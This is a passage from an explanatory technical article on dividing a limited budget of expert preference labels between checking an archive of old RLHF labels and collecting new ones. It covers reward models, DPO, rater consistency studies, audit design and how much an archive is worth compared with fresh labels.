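# Dividing a fixed budget of expert feedback between archived labels and new ones

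## What expert time can buy

Developers use expert judgments to train and check AI systems on work that no automatic test grades well, such as legal memos and treatment plans. Usually, an expert reads a prompt and two responses, then records which response is better. This record is called a preference label. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that use preference labels to train a model to produce more of what the experts preferred.

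A team that has trained more than one model this way has an archive of labels, most of which compare responses from an older model. The raters may have left since, and their instructions may have changed. The team can also request new labels, but only as many as its experts have time for. It has to decide how many of the experts' hours go to checking and repairing the archive and how many go to rating new material. This budget is measured in expert judgments, each of which is one expert's rating of one item.

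### From comparisons to a trained model

Researchers call the model under training the policy, because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. There are two main routes from labels to a better policy, and Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, derive one from the other. Both begin with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a numerical quality, its reward r, and that the rewards fix the chance of each outcome:

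```
P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))
```

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Suppose response A has reward 2 and response B has reward 1. Then A wins with probability σ(2 − 1), or about 73%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, since only the gap enters the formula. Preference labels can therefore show how much better one response is than another to the same prompt, but not the absolute reward of either.

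On the first route the team trains a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores until they make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Each label adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the expert's choice. In the example, a label for A costs 0.31 and a label for B costs 1.31. Reinforcement learning follows. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the policy towards high scores while charging it for moving away from its starting point:

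```
maximise  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
```

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is a response, π is the policy and π_ref is the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement.

The second route, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model. The maximisation above has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for r gives the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, plus a rescaling term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two responses to one prompt, so the rescaling term cancels:

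```
P(A beats B) = σ( β·log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β·log[π(B)/π_ref(B)] )
```

The team can now fit the policy to the labels directly.

In the exact solution with β at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the policy's odds of giving A rather than B by exp(10), about 22,000. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, although it produces a split of only 52.5% to 47.5% in the labels. A slight lean in an old archive, say towards longer answers, can therefore have an obvious effect on the trained model even when it is nearly invisible in the data.

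The main difference for the budget is that a reward model can score responses nobody has rated, while standard DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset. A reward model trained on old labels can therefore guide training on the new model's outputs without more expert time, to the extent that its scores are accurate on those outputs.

### Offline, online and mixed strategies

An offline strategy trains only on labels that were fixed before training began. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes most existing pipelines as offline, with results limited by the dataset's quality and coverage. Coverage is how closely the compared responses resemble those that the trained model, or the best model, would give. Offline labels can still be new. A team that spends every expert hour this month on fresh labels for its current model, then closes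 the dataset before training, is working offline.

An online strategy requests labels during training, on responses the current policy produces. These responses are on-policy data, and responses from any other source are off-policy. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people who collect preference data use "on-policy" loosely, for responses from the current family of models. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used on-policy data in the strict sense in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They had a policy answer each of 64 prompts twice, collected a choice between each pair of answers, and adjusted the reward model and the policy slightly. They then used the adjusted policy for the next 64 prompts.

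Collecting labels periodically, in rounds, falls between the two. In the version Asghari and colleagues tested, they first collected 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, on the starting model's responses and trained a policy on them. In the second round, they collected another 25,600 labels on that policy's responses, then trained a new reward model and a new policy, both from the original starting point, on all 51,200. Shorter rounds bring larger gains but require a greater number of complete training runs.

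It is hard to tell from their headline result how much the timing matters. Their best online method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match an offline run that used 200,000. But that method also used the reward model's uncertainty to help choose responses, so updating during training does not account for the whole tenfold gain. The rater was also simulated, using a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro that answered immediately and never changed its standards. Human experts have to be scheduled. Lambert describes vendors delivering labels in weekly batches, typically over six weeks, and says experts in high-demand subjects, such as mathematics and coding, must be booked weeks ahead. A team that buys expert labels this way is collecting them periodically, even if it calls its method online.

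A mixed strategy, called "hybrid" in many papers, trains on archived and new labels together. Periodic collection is close to a mixed strategy from the second round on, because the first round's labels then describe a model that the team has replaced.

The strategies differ in how consistent the raters must be. The Bradley-Terry model treats all the labels as coming from a single reward function. Training on the archive alone therefore assumes that today's experts would apply the same reward function as the people who labeled the archive. Training on new labels alone requires only that today's experts be consistent with one another while the labels are being collected. Fitting one model to both sets again assumes that the two groups share a reward function, unless the method gives the archive less weight or models the difference between the groups. If that difference is systematic, it is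 a preference shift, and adding more archived labels will not average it away.

### What an hour costs

Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data for AI developers, is the best-documented buyer of expert time. Mercor says its contracted rate averages $90 an hour and its payouts exceed $4 million a day. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story from August reprinted in The Star, reports that the same daily sum goes to 30,000 contractors. In January, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026) reported a claimed average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day, so the average rate seems to have changed little over the year while daily payouts doubled.

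Hourly pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, across 3,262 rates on 49 platforms, with a typical range of $35 to $150. The platform can matter as much as the profession. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, median rates across platforms run from $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing and from $20 to $141 for law, partly because platforms hire in different countries. At the top end, OpenTrain AI's *Civil Rights Attorney, BigLaw* (2026), an August listing, offers $140 to $400 an hour to a lawyer with an active US licence for work that includes judging AI-generated legal answers. These are all advertised or contracted rates for the worker. A team that buys through a vendor also pays the vendor's margin, and Lambert puts a small preference-data contract at about $500,000.

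The time each judgment takes varies far more than the hourly rate. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, fewer than 20 trained annotators spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubric scoring with side-by-side judgments, reports a median of 4.7 minutes per evaluation. Its data also include 56 recorded times between half an hour and 54 hours, presumably because people left the task open, so a team that budgets from its own logs should use medians. For *GDPval* (2025), a test made of real professional tasks, each comparison took experts over an hour on average. They had to read reference files and finished work, then justify their rankings in writing.

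| Time per judgment | Judgments in 100 hours | Cost of each at $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 36,000 | $0.25 |
| 4.7 minutes | about 1,280 | about $7 |
| 1 hour | 100 | $90 |

How a team should divide its budget depends heavily on which row it is in. A team with 36,000 judgments can run a large audit using a small share of them, while a team with 100 may not have enough for both a useful audit and a useful test set.

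### Five purchases that compete for the same hours

An expert hour can go to any of the following.

- Auditing archived labels. Current experts rate a random sample of archived pairs again, without seeing the old answers. This audit sample gives an estimate of how good the archive is.
- Relabelling archived pairs. Here the aim is repair, so the team picks pairs that look doubtful or that matter most to training, and replaces the old label with a new one.
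- Labelling new pairs of old responses. If the archive holds four responses to a prompt and raters compared only two of them, five more comparisons are available without generating anything. The responses are still an older model's.
- Labelling the current model's outputs. These labels describe what the policy does now, including any faults the older model did not have.
- Building a test set. The team keeps these judgments out of training and uses them to find out whether training worked.

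Some expert judgments can serve more than one purpose. An audit judgment is also a current expert's label on an old pair, so it can be added to the training data after the audit. Relabelled pairs are poor evidence about the archive as a whole, because the team chose them for looking wrong. Test judgments can't be used for anything else without compromising the test.

Test sets are also where research papers can most easily avoid using expert time. Asghari and colleagues held out 1,000 prompts for choosing among settings and saved versions of the policy, and another 1,000 for the final score, and a simulator supplied every verdict. If people gave the verdicts at 4.7 minutes each, comparing one version of the policy against a baseline on 1,000 prompts would take 78 hours.

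New labels on the current model's outputs may not be informative either. Lambert reproduces a pair of ChatGPT responses so close in content that choosing between them provides little information. He also expects teams to discard a larger share of the early batches in a contract because of quality problems. A usable label therefore costs more than a single judgment.

Archived labels are already paid for, and the computing needed to train on them costs very little compared with new expert labels. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) measured a computing cost of about $0.0003 per example for DPO on a model with 8 billion parameters, updating only a small set of added weights. At that rate, training on 100,000 archived labels would cost $30. Having experts rate all 100,000 again, at 4.7 minutes each and $90 an hour,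 would take about 7,800 hours and cost about $700,000.

Nothing in the archive shows which labels are worth keeping, and using all of them may achieve little. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a starting set barely improved the reward model, whereas adding curated pairs improved it steadily. An archive that one team collected under one set of instructions may well be cleaner than the 16-million-pair mixture behind that result, but the team will not know until experts spend time checking it. As a compromise, experts can audit a random sample, which gives an estimate of the archive's quality in a small fraction of the time needed to rate everything again.

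### The budget as an optimisation problem

Let n1 to n5 be the number of judgments spent on the five purchases, t1 to t5 the hours that one judgment of each kind takes, and H the total hours available. Let V(π) be the average reward that current experts would give the final policy's responses, on the prompts it will meet in use. The problem is then:

```
choose      n1, n2, n3, n4, n5 ≥ 0
to maximise E[V(π)]
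subject to  t1·n1 + t2·n2 + t3·n3 + t4·n4 + t5·n5 ≤ H
```

The archive affects the answer through π. It does not appear in the constraint because its labels use no further hours. If each purchase has diminishing returns, the last hour spent on each purchase in the best plan adds the same amount to V. Otherwise, the team could gain by moving an hour from a purchase where it adds less to one where it adds more.

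Audits and test sets don't fit this rule well. Relabelling and new labels change the training data and so change the policy, while an audit improves the policy mainly by changing a decision, such as whether to keep the archive, drop it or give it less weight. If a team would use the whole archive whatever the audit showed, the audit provides only a few extra labels. The same is true of a test set that could not change which version of the model the team releases. It therefore makes sense to use a small part of the budget on the audit and divide the rest after seeing the result.

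Nobody knows V in advance, so no team can solve the problem exactly, but it may not need to. Wang and colleagues studied a related question, how to divide an annotation budget between example answers for supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate them) and data for the reinforcement learning or DPO stage that follows. They mapped all the splits whose performance came within a set tolerance of the best. With models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and a tolerance of 10%, those splits covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. Splits that worked on small models also tended to work on larger ones. Since training costs so much less than expert time, a team could use the labels it already has to test several splits on a small model before committing the remaining hours.

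That result is encouraging, but it only partly applies here. Neither side of the split was an archive of doubtful quality, and a 10% loss may exceed the entire gain a team hopes for from new labels. The analysis also excludes budgets below 5,000 examples, because the results there were too noisy to interpret. At 4.7 minutes per judgment, 5,000 labels take about 390 expert hours. Many expert budgets are smaller than that, and for them a flat optimum is still a guess.

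## Checking that old and new ratings agree

Rater consistency, which every strategy requires to some degree, is really five assumptions, and an archive can satisfy some of them while failing others.

- Each rater is stable over time. Someone who preferred response A in March would choose it again in December.
- Raters share one target. When they disagree, somebody has slipped, and with enough care they would all give the same answer.
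- The instructions have not changed. A label that records which answer is more thorough may be the wrong label for a team that now wants the more useful one.
- Noise is equally large in both sets. The old panel made random errors about as often as the current one does.
- Answers do not depend on which pairs the raters see. Bradley-Terry gives a response one reward, whatever it competes against. In practice, a mediocre memo may look better after a run of bad ones.

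Each strategy needs a different version of the list.

| Assumption | Offline, archive only | Online | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater is stable | From the archive's date until now | While collection lasts | From the archive's date until now |
| Raters share one target | Old panel and current experts | Current experts only | Old panel and current experts |
| Instructions are the same | Since the archive began | While collection lasts | Since the archive began |
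| Noise is equally large | Not needed, as there is only one set | Not needed, as there is only one set | Needed, unless the method fits a noise level to each set |
| Answers do not depend on the pairs | Needed in full, because old pairs must predict choices between new responses | Needed only as far as the policy changes between batches | Needed in full, because one reward function must fit both kinds of pair |

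The online column also describes an offline run on this month's labels, except in the last row, because the policy moves away from the rated responses during training. If the old raters have left, we need to know whether they and the current experts share a target, and the old raters' stability no longer matters by itself.

There is some evidence against the last assumption. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four AI models to mental-health prompts. One of the eight scales, from 1 to 5, measured how clearly a response explained the limits of what an AI can do. On this scale, the psychiatrists' ratings deviated from their average by 0.92 points for GPT-5's responses and 0.76 for Grok-4's, although the raters and rubric were the same. A reliability figure from an old model's responses may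 therefore be wrong for a new model's.

### Careless raters and mistaken raters

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, describe a rater's competence with two numbers. Deliberateness, β, is how strictly the rater acts on their own view of what is good. (It has nothing to do with the β that penalizes movement away from the starting model.) Knowledge, λ, is how close that view is to the truth. For a choice between two responses, the model is:

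```
P(rater prefers A) = σ( β · ⟨φ(A) − φ(B), ϑ⟩ )
ϑ ~ Normal(θ, I/λ²)
```

φ turns a response into a list of numbers, one for each feature, and θ holds the correct weight for each feature. The rater uses ϑ, an imperfect copy of θ that approaches θ as λ grows. The angle brackets denote the sum of the differences in features, each multiplied by the rater's weight for that feature. At β = 0 the rater chooses between the two responses at random, and at very high β the rater almost always picks the one that scores better under ϑ.

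Suppose only accuracy should count, with a weight of 1, but one rater also gives length a weight of 0.5. Response A is one unit more accurate, and response B is three units longer. A is better by 1, but B is ahead by 0.5 under this rater's weights. The rater picks B 62% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 10, so taking more care (a higher β) makes this rater's labels worse.

Only the slips described by β behave like random noise. They are independent from one label to the next, so they tend to cancel over many labels. A rater's ϑ is drawn once and affects every label that person gives, so collecting more labels from the same rater gives a sharper estimate of ϑ, including its errors. Adding raters does help in this model, because the model assumes their values of ϑ are centred on θ. That assumption is optimistic for a panel that learned the task from one instruction sheet.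 AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats systematic human error in training signals as an open problem, including cases where the model knows more about the task than its raters. In those cases, a whole panel could miss the same flaw.

If the archive and the new labels are not equally noisy, they have different values of β. If β was 0.5 for the old panel and is 2 for the current one, a true reward gap of 1 produces a 62% majority in the archive and an 88% majority among the new labels. Both majorities favour the same response. But a reward model that learns from both sets will infer smaller gaps for prompts that appear mostly in the archive, and training will then push less hard on those prompts even where the true gaps are just as large. A difference in ϑ can be more damaging, because it can reverse the majority.

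Agnihotri and colleagues built the model for a learning algorithm that takes β and λ as inputs. In their simulations, the final policy improved as either input increased. In the basic version, one rater supplies both the archived and the new labels, so the model allows for a flawed archive but not for a change of panel. They note, however, that it extends to several raters with different competence.

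### How often people repeat their own answers

Test-retest agreement is the share of items that a rater answers the same way the second time. It is the most direct check on stability, but few teams can calculate it from existing data because people rarely rate the same output twice.

The best figure for how often experts repeat their own ratings comes from *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a platform where researchers choose between two AI answers to a question about scientific literature. The team took 400 votes by trained researchers, 100 from each of four fields, and had the same people vote again at least two weeks later. They made the same choice 94% of the time, ranging from 91% in healthcare to 96% in the humanities and social sciences.

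A retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found much lower agreement. The study's 87 participants, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair used personal information about them, and the other did not. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

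| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The difference between strong and slight preferences is unsurprising, and the researchers later tested their reward model only on strong ones. But the sample is small, so the overall rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the 15-point difference between the rows has one of about 22. Neither margin accounts for the data coming from only ten people. The scale also had an "about the same" option, and moving to it from "slightly better" counted as a change, so some of the 32% did not reverse their choice.

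Agreement here was lower after three days than after two weeks, even though people remember more of their earlier ratings after a shorter delay. This suggests that the task and the raters matter more than the interval. It also means that a team can't safely use a retest figure from someone else's project.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a public dataset in which people score AI responses from 1 to 100. They found 683 pairs where one person had scored responses to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of the pairs (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart. The median annotator had gaps this large in 56% of their own pairs, so some consistent annotators with many pairs presumably lowered the overall rate.

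Forty-four of the 136 conflicts involved exactly the same prompt and response. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team attributed 25 of the 44 to what survey researchers call non-attitudes, where people give an answer without having an opinion, and another 14 to opinions formed on the spot. These 44 cases can't be used to estimate a retest rate, because the team selected them for being inconsistent. They do show that labels are unstable when nothing important separates two responses, since the rater still has to choose an answer.

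Ghafouri and colleagues also found that in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content as 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If an archive came from a less reliable panel than the current one, its labels may also be more lenient, and some of what looks like extra noise will be a systematic shift.

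*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) has the longest interval between ratings. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, three times per myth, with five weeks to ten months between attempts. She placed the segment boundaries fairly consistently, but agreement on the functions was only 0.17 to 0.29 by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In two of the myths, she began the same function one step earlier or later than before much more often than chance would produce. This is one person on a very interpretive task, which is far from choosing between two legal memos. Still, it shows that an expert can fail to reproduce her own labels even when she designed the categories, and that her changes need not be random.

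### How often experts agree with one another

Agreement between experts mixes two things, each person's slips and real differences in what they want. Recent studies report very different levels of it.

Three of the studies used side-by-side comparisons. Zhao and colleagues had a second researcher from a similar field judge each of their 400 pairs. *GDPval* compared finished professional work. *Ideation Arena* (2026) had 105 researchers choose between AI-generated research ideas, and 3,888 of the pairs had at least two reviewers.

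Other studies had physicians mark single answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers from five small models were correct. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) measured agreement between physicians who scored answers against a rubric. The largest dataset is HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, in which 186 physicians judged whether responses met specific criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of those judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026).

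| Study | What the experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Which literature answer is better | 82% |
| *GDPval* | Which piece of professional work is better | 71% |
| *Ideation Arena* | Which research idea is better overall | 56.8%, with ties as half votes |
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | Whether a clinical answer is correct | 84.1% |
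| *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* | Rubric scores on two clinical tasks | 77% and 88% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a response meets a criterion | Unanimous in 77.5% of cases |

These percentages are not directly comparable because the agreement expected by chance differs. Two people who choose at random between A and B agree half the time, but two physicians who mark most answers as incorrect will agree more often than that, even without reading them. The German study's 84.1% corresponds to a kappa of 0.61, about what 81% agreement would give on evenly balanced pairs. By this measure, the physicians were no more consistent than the researchers in *SciArena*, although their question sounds more objective.

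A ranking based on thousands of votes can be reliable even when agreement on single pairs is low. *Ideation Arena* recalculated its ranking of models with a random half of the panel, and the ranking barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.98. Training requires more from the votes than ranking does, because the model being trained has to learn which features of a response earned the vote.

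The best evidence on where disagreement comes from is for HealthBench, where Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the physicians' verdicts into parts. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4%, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. So there was no small group of bad raters to exclude, and a new panel of similar physicians would probably be about as strict overall while still disagreeing on many individual cases. The 81.8% combines physicians' differing views of a case with each physician's own inconsistency. Separating the two requires repeated ratings by the same person, which is a good reason to include repeats in an audit.

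They also found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. This is useful for an archive because a team can sometimes restore missing context, such as an attachment the old raters had and the new ones lack. However, the effect explained only about 3% of the variation.

The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study are the extreme case of disagreement. They had a 90-minute calibration session and detailed descriptions of every point on every scale, yet only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses they rated. They disagreed most about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, the topics on which a safety team would most want reliable labels.

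Calibration worked much better in *SciEval* (2026). Two science education researchers scored 29 lessons against a set of quality criteria and agreed 60.6% of the time. After further training, they rescored the same lessons and agreed 89.7% of the time. Some of that gain may come from having seen the lessons before, but the researchers reached 95% agreement later in the project. Many scores changed even though the researchers and lessons were the same, so labels from before and after a calibration session should count as two archives.

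A change of panel can have its own effect on ratings. *ClinConsensus* (2026) had two separate groups of physicians grade the same responses, one mostly residents and the other mostly senior doctors. An automated grader's agreement score was 0.779 with one group and 0.738 with the other, where 1 is perfect agreement. This modest difference gives a rough idea of what to expect when the panel's seniority changes but the task stays the same.

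### Running the audit

An audit has to measure both how often current experts agree with the old labels and how often they agree with each other, because the first figure is hard to interpret without the second. If experts agree with the archive 70% of the time, the old labels are fine when the experts' agreement with each other is also 70%, but have a problem when it is 90%.

1. Draw pairs at random from the whole archive, in proportion to the date and the version of the instructions. Pairs that someone has flagged as suspicious belong in a separate relabelling batch.
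2. Remove the old answer, the date and the names of the models. Decide by coin toss which response goes on the left.
3. Shuffle the archived pairs in with new ones, so that the experts can't tell which they are judging and can't settle into a different standard for old material.
4. Have a second current expert independently rate some of the same pairs.
5. After at least two weeks, show each expert some of their own pairs again, with left and right swapped. A rater who always chooses the left-hand response would look perfectly consistent without the swap and perfectly inconsistent with it.
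6. Record how strong each preference is, and allow "no preference".

If the team still has the old instructions, experts can judge some of the pairs under them. If agreement is high under the old instructions but low under the new ones, that suggests the instructions are the cause rather than the people. Some of the repeats should use the current model's responses, because reliability can differ between models.

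*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for how robots should behave in social situations, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios, chosen at random. Every participant gets the same 20, so differences in consistency can't come from some people having harder items. The benchmark then gives more weight to participants whose repeated answers match their earlier ones more often.

Weighting experts by their consistency is riskier than the design. Twenty repeats measure one person's consistency to within about 17 points either way, which is too imprecise for ranking individuals, though 200 repeats across ten people give a reasonable estimate for the panel. Consistency also doesn't show whether someone has understood the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every retest. Weighting by consistency could give such a person more influence,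 and asking experts to explain some of their choices is probably the only way to discover the misunderstanding.

### From agreement to accuracy

Test-retest agreement understates how good single labels are, because either of the two answers may be the slip. Let p be the chance that a rater gives the answer they would settle on after careful thought. If slips are independent, the two answers match when both are right or both are wrong:

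```
a = p² + (1 − p)²
p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2
```

If the agreement rate a is 80%, the square root is √0.6, or about 0.775, which implies a label accuracy p of about 88.7%.

| Test-retest agreement | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|
| 58.6% | 71% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 73.9% | 85% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 94% | 97% |

The first three rows use the rates from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and are approximate, because the formula does not account for "about the same" ratings. The last row uses the rate from *SciArena*, whose voters could also declare a tie.

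The delay between ratings matters because raters who remember their earlier answers break the independence assumption. If they repeat a remembered answer on 30% of the items, 80% overall agreement means only 71% agreement on the items they judged afresh, and their estimated accuracy falls from 89% to 83%.

Variation in difficulty has a similar effect, and no delay will remove it. If half the pairs are obvious and the other half are coin tosses, agreement and true accuracy are both 75%, but the formula gives 85%. Some error of this kind is unavoidable, because under the Bradley-Terry model raters make more mistakes on close pairs. But the error is bounded. If d = 2p − 1, then a = (1 + d²)/2, so agreement depends on the average of d² across pairs, while accuracy depends on the average of d. For numbers between 0 and 1, the average of d is at least the average of d² and at most its square root.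 Average accuracy therefore lies between a and the formula's answer, provided the raters are right at least half the time on every pair and don't remember their earlier ratings. For 80% agreement, it is between 80% and 89%.

A retest works worst when a rater has a fixed bias. A rater who always prefers the longer response will agree with their earlier ratings 100% of the time, whatever the quality of their labels. In the terms Agnihotri and colleagues use, a retest can detect a low β but not a poor ϑ.

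Comparing raters with each other shows some of what a retest misses. If two raters are trying to make the same judgments and make errors equally often, they should agree with each other as often as each agrees with their own earlier ratings. In *SciArena*, raters agreed with each other 82% of the time and with themselves 94% of the time. In the humanities and social sciences, the figures were 78% and 96%. Memory may have raised the retest figures, but probably not enough to explain gaps this large. Most of the disagreement between these researchers seems to come from stable differences in what they value or know.

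The same reasoning gives an estimate for the old panel. If c is the rate at which current experts agree with the archive, then:

```
c = p_old · p_new + (1 − p_old)(1 − p_new)
p_old = (c + p_new − 1) / (2·p_new − 1)
```

Suppose current experts agree with each other 80% of the time and with the archive 70% of the time. Then p_new is 0.887 and p_old is 0.76. The calculation uses agreement between current experts, rather than their individual retest rates, because the target is the current panel's shared standard. With 200 audited pairs, the 70% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so p_old is somewhere between 0.68 and 0.84 even if the 80% is exact.

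The calculation assumes that the whole shortfall comes from random errors by the old raters. An old panel that made no such errors but had different standards could have produced the same 70%.

### Telling noise from a preference shift

The direction of the disagreements can help distinguish rater error from a shift in preferences. If both panels apply the same standard and make mistakes equally often, changes from the old answer to the new one should be equally common in each direction. A shift in preferences makes one direction more common.

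A shift in preference from left to right means nothing when responses are placed randomly, so the team needs to test a feature such as length, number of citations or the presence of a disclaimer. Suppose an audit of 200 pairs produces 60 disagreements, and in 50 of those one response is clearly longer. If 36 of the 50 changes favor the shorter response and 14 favor the longer, noise is a poor explanation, because fifty coin tosses would split at least that unevenly only about three times in a thousand. The team should choose its features before looking at the results, because if it tests twenty, one will probably look significant by luck.

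The test needs care when one panel is noisier than the other, because a more accurate panel will correct the old panel's slips, and those corrections will lean towards whatever features good responses tend to have. Looking at several features together helps, because extra noise moves every preference towards an even split in roughly the same proportion, and never past it. Suppose the archive favours the longer response in 60% of the audited pairs and the one with more citations in 70%. A noisier panel with the same standards might give 55% and 60%. If the current experts choose the longer response only 40% of the time, extra noise can't explain the change. In the competence model, changing β scales all the feature weights together, and changing ϑ alters their proportions.

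The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study clearly differed in how generously they scored. Rater A gave a higher score than rater C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. On the scale for stating an AI's limits, C gave a 2 to 92% of the responses, including 163 of the 170 that A rated 4. Averaging their scores gives a standard that neither of them holds. In interviews, C said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, while A was satisfied if the response didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help.

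Only some of these differences would carry over to preference labels. Someone who marks every response two points lower still ranks them in the same order, so strictness alone doesn't affect a side-by-side comparison. The difference about reminders would remain, because C would lean towards a response with a reminder over one without, while A might not care. A team that converts archived scores into preference labels should therefore compare only scores from the same rater, or it will turn differences in strictness into false preferences.

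Changes to the written standard are a good source of features to test. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which sets out the values that guide its Claude models. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reported that the document moved from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, and that Anthropic uses it in training, including to rank responses. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies to the company's general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so even labels from the same month may follow different standards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a comparable document, the Model Spec, as a formal framework for model behaviour. Teams whose raters use such a document should record which version each label was based on.

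A random audit can miss a change in standards. If 5% of the archived labels were based on rules the team has since dropped, and current experts would reverse every one of them, overall agreement falls by at most 5 points, which is within the margin of error for 200 pairs. The team can find such a shift with fewer expert judgments by comparing the two versions of the instructions, picking out archived pairs on which they would lead to different labels, and having experts judge a few dozen of those. These pairs should be a separate batch, left out of the overall agreement figure.

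## Estimating how many fresh labels an archive is worth

After an audit, a team knows roughly how far the archive's standard is from the current one. To divide the budget, it needs to convert that difference into the archive's effective number of labels, which is the number of fresh labels that would give as much information as the whole archive. There is an exact formula for this when the team wants to estimate a single quantity.

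### A single win rate

Suppose the team wants to know how often current experts prefer a legal memo with a summary at the top to the same memo without one. Each label is 1 if the expert prefers the memo with the summary and 0 if they prefer the one without. The labels have variance s², which is 0.25 when experts prefer the summary about 50% of the time and still 0.21 at 30% or 70%.

The average of n archived labels can be wrong for two reasons. Chance adds s²/n to the expected squared error, and this part shrinks as the archive grows. The old raters' win rate may also differ from the current experts' by some shift. The team does not know its direction, but has an idea of its typical size t, and the shift adds t² however many labels there are. An average of m fresh labels has only the chance error, s²/m. The archive is worth the m at which the two errors are equal:

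```
s²/m = s²/n + t²
m    = n / (1 + n·t²/s²)
```

As n grows, m approaches s²/t² but never exceeds it. For example, if an archive has 20,000 labels, s² is 0.25 and the typical shift is 5 percentage points, then n·t²/s² is 200 and the archive is worth 20,000/201, or about 100 fresh labels. If the typical shift is 1 point, the archive is worth 20,000/9, or about 2,200.

| Typical shift | Worth of 1,000 archived labels | Worth of 20,000 | Upper limit |
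|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20,000 | None |
| 1 point | 714 | 2,222 | 2,500 |
| 2 points | 385 | 606 | 625 |
| 5 points | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 points | 24 | 25 | 25 |

At 4.7 minutes per judgment and $90 an hour, 100 fresh labels cost about $700 and 2,222 cost about $15,700. The size of the shift therefore matters far more than the size of the archive. With a 5-point shift, the last 19,000 archived labels add only as much as about nine fresh ones. If the team could halve that shift by discarding half the archive, such as everything labelled under old instructions, the remainder would be worth 385 fresh labels instead of 100.

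Extra noise in the archive also counts towards t, because it pulls win rates towards 50%. If the old panel got 10% of its labels backwards, a true win rate of 70% would appear as 66%, a shift of 4 points.

### Weights for pooling

The team can also average the two sources. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, give the weights that minimise the expected squared error. If the sources are independent and m is now the number of fresh labels the team has bought, the archive's share is:

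```
weight on archive = (s²/m) / (s²/m + s²/n + t²)
```

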